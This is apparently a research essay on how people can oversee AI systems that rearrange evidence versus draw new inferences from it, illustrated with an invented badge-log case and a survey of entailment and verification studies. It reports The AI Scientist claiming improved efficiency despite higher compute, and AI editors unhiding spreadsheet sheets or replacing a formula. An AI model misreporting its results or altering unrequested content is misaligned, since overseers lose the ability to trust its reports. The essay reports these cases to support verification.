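# Overseeing AI that reorganizes evidence and AI that draws new inferences from it

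## Rearranging evidence and inferring from it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do much of the reading that comes before a decision. They summarize documents, find passages in large collections, put records in order and write research reports. Some of their sentences only rearrange their source material, and anyone who has that material can check them against it. Others draw a conclusion that the material does not contain, and checking those requires something more, such as fresh evidence, a repeated experiment, a proof or an expert's judgement. Oversight, meaning people's ability to catch and correct these systems' mistakes, depends partly on telling the two kinds of sentence apart.

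### The badge file

In an invented case, a laptop has gone missing from a laboratory, and the investigator has three records. The door log shows badge 114 entering the lab at 21:02 and leaving at 21:40. The staff list assigns badge 114 to an employee named Rao. The inventory lists the laptop as present at 18:00 and missing at 08:00 the next morning. Each record is a source, which here means any document, record or dataset that an AI system received or retrieved. The investigator gives all three to an AI system, which returns an account containing four statements. A statement is one assertion that can be true or false by itself.

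The statement "Badge 114 entered at 21:02" is copied from the door log. The reviewer can check it in seconds by finding the row and comparing the digits, without knowing anything about laboratories or Rao.

No record states that "Rao's badge was in the lab for 38 minutes," but a reviewer can verify it by looking up badge 114 in the staff list and subtracting the entry time in the door log from the exit time. A careful reviewer also checks the date on the staff list, since badges can be reassigned. Two reviewers with the same file will arrive at the same 38 minutes without needing any other evidence.

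The claim "Rao was in the lab" goes beyond the three records. A door reader registers a badge, so the claim also depends on the premise that Rao was carrying it. Most people carry their own badges, but nothing in the records indicates whether Rao did that night. The reviewer has to find evidence outside the file, such as camera footage, a colleague who was in the corridor, or a login on a machine inside the room.

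A reviewer would test the explanation that Rao took the laptop against other explanations. The inventory leaves a fourteen-hour gap, and the badge record accounts for 38 minutes of it. With proof that Rao was in the room, the reviewer would still want to know who else came in during the gap, whether the lab has a second door, and whether somebody sent the laptop for repair or miscounted at 08:00.

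The entry time and the 38 minutes are rearrangements because they follow from the sources and background knowledge that everyone involved accepts, with no other premise. Rao's presence in the lab and Rao's guilt are new inferences because they depend on a premise or judgement that the sources do not supply. A rearrangement is entailed by its sources. Strictly, a text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is true. On a looser, everyday test, the statement need only be almost certainly true when the text is. The file entails the 38 minutes on both tests. It does not strictly entail that Rao was in the lab, though some readers would say it does on the looser test.

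Drawing a new inference is not in itself an error, because the investigator wants to know who took the laptop, and a system that could only look things up and subtract would be of limited use.

### From language model to deep research system

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and it writes by making these predictions one after another. On its own, it answers from what it learned in training, and the reader has no document to consult. With retrieval, the system searches a collection or the web for relevant passages and passes them to the model along with the question. Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above many of its search results, are a familiar example. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google presents them as grounded in top web results.

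The output is often a summary, a shorter text that keeps the main content of a longer one. Researchers have long distinguished between extractive and abstractive summarization. An extractive system copies sentences from the document. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes an abstractive system as one that distils the key information and rewrites it. Most earlier systems were extractive, according to *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025). Language models have since made rewriting the norm.

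That older distinction concerns wording, so it only partly matches the one in the badge file. "Someone used badge 114 to get in shortly after nine" is abstractive but still a rearrangement. Two faithfully copied sentences placed side by side, one about Rao's badge leaving at 21:40 and one about the missing laptop, can push a reader toward a conclusion. Rewriting also seems to require different abilities from inference. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) tested eight reasoning strategies on eight datasets, along with three reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Letting a reasoning model reason more did not reliably improve its summaries and sometimes made them less consistent with the document's facts.

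A deep research system searches many sources and writes a long report with citations. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, contrasts it with plain retrieval, which typically runs a fixed search over a prepared collection. A deep research system splits the question into smaller ones, searches, reads, keeps and revises notes, searches again and then writes. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists products including OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit. Several agents, each a model with its own task, may share the work. In the system that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, a planner writes a plan, researchers write short notes, and a writer composes the report from the plan, the notes and a list of web addresses. A sentence in the finished report may therefore be based on a note about a page rather than on the page itself.

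This explains the interest in provenance, a record of which sources and operations produced a statement. For the 38-minute figure, the record would contain the two door times, the staff-list row, the match on badge 114 and the subtraction. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) defines provenance more narrowly, as the smallest part of a text that supports an answer. It allows for several such parts, since the same police officers, for example, may appear in an internal affairs report, a court hearings report and an incident summary. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that the standard provenance formats record what a system ran but not why a claim is right.

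A hallucination is content that the system's sources do not support, whether or not it is true. If the account of the missing laptop added that Rao wore a grey coat, that would be a hallucination even if Rao did wear one. *From Intent to Evidence* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from facts to the links between them. A system also hallucinates when it asserts that one thing implies another and no evidence connects the two. By this definition, "the records show that Rao took the laptop" is a hallucination about the records, while "Rao may have taken the laptop" is a hypothesis.

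### Why one check does not serve for both

A verification regime is the set of checks that a kind of statement must pass, who performs them, and what happens when one fails. The thesis is that rearrangements and new inferences need different regimes. A clerk or a program can check the entry time and the 38 minutes against the file alone, and if either figure is wrong, the remedy is to correct it. The claim that Rao was present needs evidence from outside the file and someone able to weigh it. If that evidence can't be found, the claim must be weakened or removed.

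A single check for everything can be too strict or too loose. If it passes only what the sources entail, it rejects both "Rao took the laptop" and the grey coat, so the investigator loses a hypothesis along with an invention. Shi and colleagues describe this difficulty in systems built to produce new ideas, where an output that looks original may rest on a fabricated connection between sources, and a high novelty score doesn't rule that out. If the check only tests whether a citation leads to a real and relevant document, "Rao was in the lab" passes, because the door log is real and covers that lab on that night.

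The AI checker in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for deep research reports, gives separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the available evidence as a whole supports it. It is instructed not to supply missing premises or use other evidence to make up for a bad citation. If new footage showed Rao in the doorway, the claim "Rao was in the lab" would have good support, but citing only the door log for it would still be inadequate.

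Rasheed and colleagues describe a messier, real case involving The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. The stated goal was to train a model with fewer resources while keeping its accuracy. Accuracy rose, but training took 23% more computation and 18% more time, and the paper still reported improved training efficiency. Anyone with the logs could check the computation and time figures, but the logs contained no explanation of why higher accuracy should count as efficiency. Independent evaluators spent hours going through code and logs to reconstruct what the system might have been optimizing.

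Some evidence suggests that inference is harder than rearrangement for models too. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models label each sentence as quotation, compression or inference and attach the source sentences behind it. They argue that a reader needs to know how a model used its evidence as much as which document it used. The models did well on quotation and struggled with inference. The test measured whether a model could identify the right evidence and name its relation to the sentence, so it doesn't show how often the inferences were true.

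Existing evaluations already tend to make this distinction. In Shi and colleagues' survey, the measures for systems that find and extract answers include exact matches and correct citations, while those for systems that propose hypotheses and run experiments include novelty, sound argument and reproducibility. But this division classifies whole systems, and a single report from one system can contain all four statements about Rao.

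### Who still opens the sources

All of this matters more because readers mostly seem not to go back to the evidence. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults throughout March 2025. People clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on about 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. The study was observational, and questions that trigger an Overview may need less follow-up, but the gap persisted when the researchers accounted for the length and form of the query.

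An experiment that Agarwal and Sen ran in early 2026 also supports this. They recruited more than 1,000 people to install a browser extension that removed Overviews for a random share of participants. When an Overview appeared, it cut ordinary clicks to outside sites by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without any click by 34.5%. In a survey afterwards, users who had seen Overviews did not rate their searches measurably better than users who had not.

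Clicks are a crude measure of checking, and many searches don't need to be checked. But in a small study by Ouyang and Narechania (2026), reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, twelve undergraduates had to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, and they still hovered over or clicked the references at rates below 25% on every system. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. References may increase trust even when users don't open them. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites a large experiment in which links and citations raised trust in AI search results even when they were wrong or invented.

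People with a professional duty to check do not obviously check more. Of 30 peer reviewers who answered a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7% said they do not thoroughly check references. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% used chatbots for news, so roughly four in ten of those users reported clicking through this often, though people may overstate how often they check.

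"Rao's badge was in the lab for 38 minutes" and "Rao was in the lab" look alike to a reader who never opens the badge file, because both are stated as fact and both can cite the door log. The sentence about Rao is then a hidden inference, a new inference whose wording or citation suggests that a source stated it.

### The trouble with the line

The main doubt about separate regimes is that the line between the two kinds of statement may be too unclear to base them on. Whether a statement needs an extra premise depends on what its reader already knows. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025) gives the example of a news text that mentions the green jackets Jack Nicklaus collected, and a model's summary that says he won the Masters Tournament six times. The winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, so a reader who follows golf sees a paraphrase, while another reader sees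 a claim that the text never makes. The paper puts such sentences in a separate category, and about 9% of the sentences in summaries by several models fell into it.

The badge file example has the same weakness. At a site where a guard compares every face with the photograph on the badge, "Rao was in the lab" is nearly as certain as the 38-minute figure, and everyone who works there knows it. It is also debatable whether calculating the 38 minutes counts as rearrangement or inference. *TRACER* (2026), which requires an AI system to attach a source passage to each sentence it writes, counts calculation as inference, along with deduction. Subtraction is rearrangement if the test is whether a statement brings in a premise from outside, but it is inference if the test is whether the system did more than copy or condense.

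A defender of separate regimes can answer that 9% leaves most sentences clearly on one side or the other. But the share of doubtful sentences could be much larger in a deep research report, which draws on many documents, often in a field its reader does not know. The summaries behind the 9% figure averaged about five sentences, and each covered one document.

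## When a statement adds nothing to its sources

Readers bring different knowledge to the same file, so a usable definition of rearrangement has to state what outside knowledge they may use. Researchers have proposed several tests of whether a text supports a statement, and the tests differ mainly in how they treat outside knowledge.

### Four tests of support

The strictest test, a verbatim match, requires the statement's exact words to appear in the source. A program can run it without any knowledge of the subject. The test rejects the 38 minutes because no record contains that figure. It also doesn't guarantee that a copied sentence is faithful to the source. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, discuss a passage from the children's book *The Giving Tree* in which a boy cuts down a tree's trunk. The narrator says the tree was happy, then adds "But not really."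 A summary that kept only the first part would match the book word for word but get the story wrong.

Logical entailment is about truth rather than wording. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) distinguishes formal entailment from semantic entailment. Formal entailment holds regardless of what the ordinary words mean. For example, "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is thin," and the same step works with any other pair of adjectives. Semantic entailment depends on what the words mean, and it holds when the conclusion is true in every possible world (every way things could be) where the premise is true. "Tom is thin" semantically entails "Tom is not overweight" because no possible world contains a thin, overweight Tom.

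Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006), in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, wanted a looser definition that would suit search, question answering and summarization. By their definition, a text entails a statement if a person reading the text would typically infer that the statement is most likely true. For example, one of their texts mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the statement to test is that he died in 1993. The people who labelled the examples counted this as entailed, even though he might have been wounded that May and died in 1994. They could assume general knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive, but not specific facts, such as what Yahoo paid for Overture.

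Annotators agreed on about 80% of these pairs. The organizers discarded the rest and then removed another 13% that looked controversial, so the dataset excludes about a third of the original pairs, presumably the most borderline ones. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* still uses the same definition. According to *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), some linguists object to the name because the task also draws on world knowledge and on what speakers imply without stating, which is more than "entailment" means in linguistics.

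The fourth test comes from the Attributable to Identified Sources framework. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) count a statement *s* as attributable to a passage *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*." The statement must make sense without its surroundings. "He was 25 years old" does not, so the annotator tests what it means in the conversation, that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage with Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports this, since subtracting one from the other gives his age. The test does not check whether the passage is correct, so "According to the door log, badge 114 entered at 21:02" passes even if the door's clock was slow.

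The tests can be ordered from strict to loose only roughly. The "according to" test relies on a reader's judgement, but Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys, so it may reject pairs that Dagan and colleagues would accept. Logical entailment can also be looser than textual entailment. The axioms of arithmetic logically entail theorems that took great effort to prove, but Korman and colleagues point out that a page of axioms doesn't help someone who asks whether such a theorem is true. On their account, the axioms do not *textually* entail the theorem.

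They also raise a problem for any test based on likelihood. If a text says that John entered a raffle with a million tickets, he most likely lost. But the text doesn't establish who won, and it would be odd to report that it said John lost. Their own definition therefore leaves out probability. It requires that a typical reader would be justified in inferring the statement itself, not just in thinking it probable.

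### Evidence plus background

A general form can accommodate most of this. Let *E* be the evidence, meaning everything in the sources, and let *B* be the background premises that a reviewer may use without finding a source for them. A statement *s* is a rearrangement if

*E* ∪ *B* ⊨ *s*

The formula means that *E* and *B* together entail *s*. In other words, there is no possible world where everything in *E* and *B* is true and *s* is false. If there is such a world, *s* is a new inference, and an argument for it needs a further premise *p* such that *E* ∪ *B* ∪ {*p*} ⊨ *s*.

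Entailment here is strict and semantic, so any background premise a statement depends on must appear in *B*, where somebody can dispute it. For example, a reader who accepts that the cardinal died in 1993 relies roughly on the premise that newspapers don't write "killed" of someone who dies months later. The looser test leaves that premise unstated. Another advantage of strict entailment is that adding a record to the file never turns a rearrangement into a new inference, though new evidence can still show that a record or a background premise was false.

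The definition is useful only if *B* is fixed before anyone looks at *s*. Otherwise a reviewer could add "if the log looks like this, Rao took the laptop" to *B*, and any conclusion would count as a rearrangement. *B* also must not entail *s* by itself. *A corpus of precise natural textual entailment problems* (Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis, 2018) gives the example of a text saying that an atomic bomb "was exploded on Hiroshima" and the statement that a bomb was dropped there. Most readers already know this, so they may accept the statement without using the text.

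The evidence must also be consistent, because a contradiction strictly entails everything. Real files often contain contradictions. If a second log showed badge 114 leaving at 21:55, the reviewer would have to attribute each time to its own log ("the door log has 21:40, the second log has 21:55"). Choosing one time would require judging which log to trust, which is a new inference.

For the badge file, the verdicts change with *B* while the three records stay the same:

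| Premises in *B* | "Rao's badge was in the lab for 38 minutes" | "Rao was in the lab" |
|---|---|---|
| Word meanings and arithmetic | Does not follow, since the staff list may be out of date | Does not follow |
| The above, and the records are accurate and current for that night | Follows | Does not follow |
| The above, and most people carry their own badges | Follows | Does not follow, though "Rao was probably in the lab" has some support |
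| The above, and a guard admits only the person pictured on the badge | Follows | Follows |

The third row has the same problem as the raffle. A premise about most people makes Rao's presence likely but leaves open whether this was an exception. The premise about the guard rules that out, and a site with a guard could reasonably add it to *B*, provided that someone removes it for nights when the guard is off duty. "Rao took the laptop" doesn't follow in any of the rows. No careful investigator would accept in advance a premise strong enough to yield it, such as that anyone in the lab that evening must be the thief.

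### How much readers fill in

Everyday judgements of support seem to rely heavily on unstated premises. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis took 150 pairs that the third textual entailment challenge had labelled as entailed, and asked three experts in logic or linguistics to look for missing premises in each pair. About half of the responses expressed some doubt. In the final compilation, 44 pairs held as they stood, 64 held once a reasonable premise was added, and 42 did not hold. The collection therefore contains between 44 and 108 rearrangements, depending on how much *B* includes.

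One text reports that a man's parents agreed on August 8 to let doctors turn off his life support. The statement that he died on August 8 needs the premises that the doctors turned it off that day and that turning it off always causes death. Another text describes Philip Morris as the company that makes Marlboro, and the statement is that Philip Morris owns the brand. All three experts noticed that a company can make a product without owning its brand. Two of them would add the missing premise to *B*, and one would not.

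The most common specific error, in 12 of the 42 rejected pairs, was treating a reported claim as a fact. If a text says the British Medical Association warns that mental health problems among children are rising, the text does not entail that they are rising unless *B* includes the premise that the association is right.

The study is small, and its authors drew the experts from their own contacts and made the final decisions themselves. Dagan and colleagues also never meant their definition to be strict. Even so, the gap between 44 and 108 is too wide to ignore.

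Korman and colleagues suggest reducing this vagueness by defining support relative to a group of readers. "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" entails "FeSO₄·7H₂O is green" for chemists, who know that both names refer to the same compound, but not for most other people. A search tool for chemists should treat the two sentences as equivalent, but a tool for the public that did so would puzzle its users. Specifying the readers would also settle the case of Ding and colleagues' sentence about Jack Nicklaus and the green jackets. Part of the apparent vagueness in the line therefore comes from not having decided who the reader is, though some remains even among similar readers, as in the Marlboro case.

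### Quotation, compression and inference

Some recent datasets label how each sentence relates to its source, and their labels superficially resemble the distinction between rearrangement and new inference. *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for tracing each sentence of a text to particular source sentences. A quotation copies all or part of a source sentence, a compression paraphrases or summarizes, and an inference follows logically from the source without appearing in it. A further label, "others," includes contradiction and negation. The annotation manual differs slightly from these definitions because it counts paraphrase of a single sentence as quotation.

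*GenProve* (Wei and colleagues) keeps the three main labels and drops "others." Quotations allow only small grammatical changes, and compressions must preserve the key information. Inferences may combine several documents or add commonsense conclusions that extend the evidence without contradicting it. *VisProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the labels to regions of text, figures and tables in scientific papers. It counts reading a value from a table cell as quotation and condensing explicit information as compression. Inference covers comparison, calculation, logical deduction and reading trends from a chart.

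The *VisProve* instructions are the most precise about combining evidence. A sentence that runs across a page break is still one quotation. Combining two explicit facts without deriving anything from them can be compression. If a conclusion requires several regions together, each of them gets the label "inference."

So "inference" is a wider category than "new inference." *VisProve* and *TRACER* both count the subtraction behind the 38 minutes as inference. "Rao was in the lab" would also be an inference if an annotator accepted it as common sense. *TROVE*'s inference label similarly covers both generalization and expansion. Generalizing "a novel" to "a book" adds no premise. The instructions describe expansion as elaborating or adding new details, which often adds a premise, and the added detail may have no support.

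The labels are also hard to apply. When Zhu and colleagues had different annotators label the same examples, agreement on the type of relation ranged from 0.49 to 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the easier task of finding the right source sentences ranged from 0.60 to 0.74. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, mislabelled 311 of 672 inferences as compression, even with help finding the relevant passages. Current models may do better, but the disagreement among annotators suggests that the categories are part of the problem.

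A reviewer who relied on these labels alone would either send every "inference" to an expert, who would waste time checking subtraction, or accept every one because the definition describes it as logically supported, which would let through the claim about Rao. In *VisProve*, about 77% of the 8,523 evidence regions are quotations, 3% compressions and 20% inferences, but the labels don't show how many of the inferences are only arithmetic.

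### Deductions that tell the reader something

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made an older version of this distinction in *The Probability of Induction* (1878), which divides reasoning into explicative and ampliative kinds. Explicative reasoning, or deduction, spells out facts that the premises already cover. Ampliative reasoning reaches facts beyond those, as when someone who has watched the tide rise many times concludes that it will rise again.

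Rearrangement is close to explicative reasoning but not identical to it. Adding the premise that tides will continue as before turns the argument about the tide into a deduction, but the conclusion is no more certain, because all the doubt now lies in that premise. Even a valid deduction is a new inference if the AI system supplied one of the premises itself, so the source of the premises matters more to someone checking the system's report than the form of the reasoning.

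Peirce's division leaves a puzzle about deduction. A common way to measure a statement's information is by the possibilities it rules out, so a statement with probability *P* carries −log₂ *P* bits. If *E* and *B* entail *s*, the probability of *s* given *E* and *B* is 1, so *s* adds −log₂ 1 = 0 bits. By this measure, a theorem gives no information to anyone who knows the axioms, and mathematicians would have nothing to discover. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction.

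Hintikka's answer was to distinguish two kinds of information. Depth information counts only consistent possibilities, and deduction cannot increase it. Surface information also counts possibilities that contain a contradiction nobody has found yet. To find the contradiction, a reasoner may have to consider more individuals, and more relations among them, than the premises mention. Each possibility eliminated this way increases surface information. No mechanical procedure can calculate depth information for every sentence, so people and programs have only surface information to work with. A proof can therefore be informative even though it adds no premise.

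Much useful work on records only rearranges what is in them. Suppose the door log had 40,000 entries instead of two, and an AI system reported that two particular contractors had never been in the building at the same time. If the records are accurate, that follows from comparing the times in the log. Yet nobody could have known it without making the comparison, and it might disprove the investigator's theory.

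### Fish oil and secret compilations

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a more famous example in medicine. His paper *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986) brought together two sets of articles that hardly cited each other. Articles on dietary fish oil reported that it made blood less viscous, platelets less likely to clump and blood vessels less constricted. Articles on Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers and toes lose circulation in the cold, described patients with viscous blood, clumping platelets and constricted vessels. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help these patients.

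"Fish oil lowers blood viscosity, and blood viscosity is high in Raynaud's patients" only combines what the articles reported, even though apparently no one had put the two findings together before. It is easy to confuse with "Fish oil relieves Raynaud's syndrome," which also assumes that the oil lowers viscosity enough to reduce the attacks. Viscous blood might accompany the attacks without causing them, and the oil's effect might be too small to matter in these patients. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah tested the idea in a controlled trial published in 1989. Fish oil delayed attacks during exposure to cold in patients with the primary form of the condition, but not in patients whose Raynaud's came with another disease. Rereading the original articles could not have established that the assumption held for only some patients.

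Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows US officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship." The association must meet the ordinary standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it. For instance, a delivery timetable, a guard roster and a floor plan might each be harmless, but someone who compared the dates could see when a storeroom full of weapons would be unguarded.

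In the notation above, the whole of *E* entails *s* with the help of *B*, but no single item *e* in *E* does. So a rearrangement can add a great deal to each source taken alone, even though it adds nothing to the sources taken together. The compilation rule is a warning against assuming that rearrangement is harmless. An AI system that only sorts and matches records could still produce something its user has no right to see. This danger is separate from error, so checking that the dates line up would confirm the association without making it any safer to publish.

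### Premises and the work of checking

These cases count heavily against basing the distinction on novelty. The contractors, Swanson's paired findings and the storeroom are all new to their readers, yet all follow from the sources. A defender of separate verification regimes can reply that the useful criteria are whether a statement needs a premise from outside the sources and what a reviewer has to do to check it, instead of novelty.

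The reply is good, but it combines two criteria that can give different results, whether a statement needs a premise missing from its sources and how much effort it takes to check. A hard theorem follows from the axioms alone, yet a specialist may need weeks to check its proof. If a source mentions only Algerians in Paris, "There are Algerians in France" needs the added premise that Paris is in France, but a reader can check that in seconds. Sorting statements by effort would put the theorem with the difficult inferences and the sentence about Algerians with the quotations.

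The premise criterion is a better basis than effort for deciding which regime a statement belongs to, because it determines what could settle whether the statement is true. When *E* and *B* entail a statement, everything needed to confirm it is already available, and enough care or computing time may be sufficient. When they don't, no amount of work on the file will be enough, and someone has to find a source for the missing premise or test it. Effort still matters for deciding who does the checking and how long it takes.

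The remaining weakness is *B*. Writing the premises down exposes disagreements like the one over Marlboro but doesn't resolve them. It is also slow. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis needed nearly six months to collect judgements on 150 short pairs. A site could probably list the background premises for its door log in an afternoon and use them for years, but nobody could do that for a deep research report that crosses several fields. The reviewer of such a report would have to start from each statement, identify the premises it needs beyond the cited passages, and decide whether the intended readers would accept each one.

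## Checking quotations, calculations and paraphrases against the source

A reviewer can confirm a rearrangement of evidence from the file alone, but some checks take much more work than others. A program can find a quotation in its source almost instantly. To check a total, somebody has to specify the calculation before it can be repeated. Paraphrases take the most work because a person or a model has to read both texts and judge whether the source supports the paraphrase.

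### Quotations that match and still mislead

A program that checks quotations by string matching searches the source for their exact words. It usually ignores differences that don't affect meaning, such as curly versus straight quotation marks, or hyphens that a PDF inserted at line breaks. If a quotation contains an ellipsis, the program searches for each piece separately and checks that the pieces appear in the right order. If a piece isn't in the source, the quotation is either wrong or from another document.

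A system can also avoid retyping by having the model give only a location, from which a program copies the text. This prevents misquotation, though the model can still give the wrong location. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design for filling evidence tables from reports of prostate cancer trials. Each value has a page number and a supporting quotation, and selecting it opens the PDF with the value highlighted. For a calculated value, the interface highlights the numbers used to calculate it.

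A highlighted number may still be the wrong one, since one page of a trial report can give the same statistic for several patient groups and dates. *EviSearch* has a separate verifier read the cited page and work out its own answer before comparing it with the extracted value. The verifier reproduced 98.9% of the values, but it runs on the same model as the extractors and may repeat their misreadings. Accuracy against clinicians' answers, over all cells of the table, was 91.7%. In a variant that removed every value the verifier rejected, 53% of the removed values were correct, so it is better to have a person review a rejected value than to delete it automatically.

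Even an exact quotation can mislead without its context. For *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people examine 1,600 summaries made entirely of text copied from news articles, produced by 16 systems that each summarized the same 100 articles. One article reports that most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest but leave their trash behind, and that this is why an Indian army team plans to go up and collect some. One summary copied the sentence about failing climbers and then the sentence beginning "That's why," but left out the text about trash between them. String matching would pass this summary, even though it reads as if the army team were going because so few climbers succeed.

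The annotators found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries. In 15.4%, a word such as "he" or "that" appeared without the text it referred to, and in 10.7% a connecting word such as "but" appeared without the text it connected to. In 3.9%, a word referred to the wrong thing, as in the Everest summary, and in 1.1% passages were falsely connected. Another 4.9% misled in some other way, including one that implied some football players and wrestlers had won a steak-eating contest.

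By the paper's definitions, only the summaries with wrong references or false connections, at most 5% of the total, contain claims that the article doesn't entail. The rest of the 30.3% are ambiguous or slanted, which wouldn't usually count as errors. The systems tested are also old, and most current ones rewrite the text instead of copying sentences from it. But the results are still useful for designing a quotation check. Copying the first three sentences of the article produced the fewest problems, presumably because references stay clear when neighbouring sentences are kept together. A program could display the text on either side of each quotation and flag any quotation that opens with a pronoun or a connecting word. Zhang and colleagues built a similar detector, and it matched the annotators' judgements better than five existing measures did.

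### Doing the sum again

Counts, sums and sorted tables are checked by recomputing them. A program takes the inputs from the source, repeats the operation in ordinary code and compares the results. For Rao's 38 minutes, it repeats the badge lookup and the subtraction. A sorted table must contain exactly the same rows as the original, duplicates included, and each row must be in the right order relative to the one before. The program has to check both conditions because a table that has lost half its rows can still be in the right order.

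Code can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing. A door log can show how many times the door opened for a badge and how many different badges were used, but counting *people* requires assuming that everyone carried their own. A program that ignores dates will calculate a negative length for a visit from 23:50 to 00:20. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) gives the example of an AI system reporting that an account exceeded its limit. Checking that the same two numbers appear in the report and the records isn't enough, because the checker also needs to compare their sizes and know their units and dates. Someone also has to set the tolerance, for instance by deciding whether "about forty minutes" is acceptable for 38. The paper also warns against giving a perfect score to an output in which the checker found nothing to check.

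Checking a statement by comparing digits can reject statements that the source supports. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe a checker that their company sells. One of its rules compares the numbers in a statement with those in its source. In a large test, the rule rejected 107 statements that the source supported and caught only 29 that it didn't. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, show how this kind of mistake happens, using the statement that water boils at 100°C and a document that gives the boiling point as 212°F. MiniCheck-7B, a specialized checking model, rejected the statement. A much smaller model that writes out its reasoning accepted it, but partway through it wrote that 100°C equals 100°F. A line of code for converting units would have given the right answer without that error.

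### Twenty edits later

An AI system that rearranges a document by splitting, merging or reformatting it can damage parts nobody asked it to change. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 language models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The test needs no answer key because every task comes with its reverse. One task splits a non-profit's ledger into one file per expense category, and its reverse merges the files back into date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger.

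Each model did ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits, with a fresh session for each edit. The documents were a few thousand tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A program written for each field then scored how much of the original content survived. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g would lower the score a lot, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg would not affect it.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
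|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

These three models did best, losing about 25% on average. The average loss across all 19 models was 50%. The main exception was Python code, which 17 models preserved almost perfectly.

A few bad round trips, each losing at least ten points, accounted for about 80% of the total loss, so a reviewer who spot-checked two or three edits could easily find nothing wrong. The weaker models mostly deleted content, which a reviewer could detect by counting rows, but that check would miss the alterations that made up most of the stronger models' errors. Giving four of the models basic tools for handling files and running code made their results slightly worse.

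The benchmark is deliberately harsh. Microsoft, the researchers' employer, calls it a stress test in a follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, and points out that commercial systems can add checks between steps. The tasks exclude anything a short program could do outright, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so the results don't show that models fail at sorting. The tested models are also no longer the latest.

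Newer systems do better on short jobs but can still change things outside the request. Wu and Wu (2026) tested OpenAI's Codex, running a model labelled gpt-6-sol, on 50 simple edits to office files in *The Last Mile Is the File*. Codex made every requested change correctly, but it also made a hidden sheet visible in eight spreadsheets. The operator of another system reported that, in a harder task, the system had replaced an AVERAGE formula with a fixed number. Recalculating the average would not catch this, because the number was correct at the time, but it would become wrong once the underlying data changed.

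Checking an edited file means comparing all of it with the original, including the parts the request didn't mention. After a series of edits, a reviewer has to compare the file with the first version, because any later version may already be damaged.

### Splitting, searching and judging

Automatic checks of paraphrase mostly follow the same steps. They split the text into single statements, search the source for relevant passages, ask a model whether the passages support each statement, and combine the verdicts. *WinSyn* (2026) includes a prompt that has one model do the splitting, searching and judging. The model marks each statement as supported, partially supported or unsupported, and the score is

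(supported + 0.5 × partially supported) / all statements

The prompt also includes an instruction to count common knowledge as supported. It doesn't specify whose knowledge, so the model chooses the background premises *B* itself.

Suppose the account of the missing laptop says, "Someone used Rao's badge to get into the lab shortly after nine, and it left about forty minutes later." A good split produces two statements:

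- Someone used Rao's badge to get into the lab shortly after nine.
- Rao's badge left the lab about forty minutes after it entered.

The splitter has replaced "it" and "later," which would mean nothing on their own.

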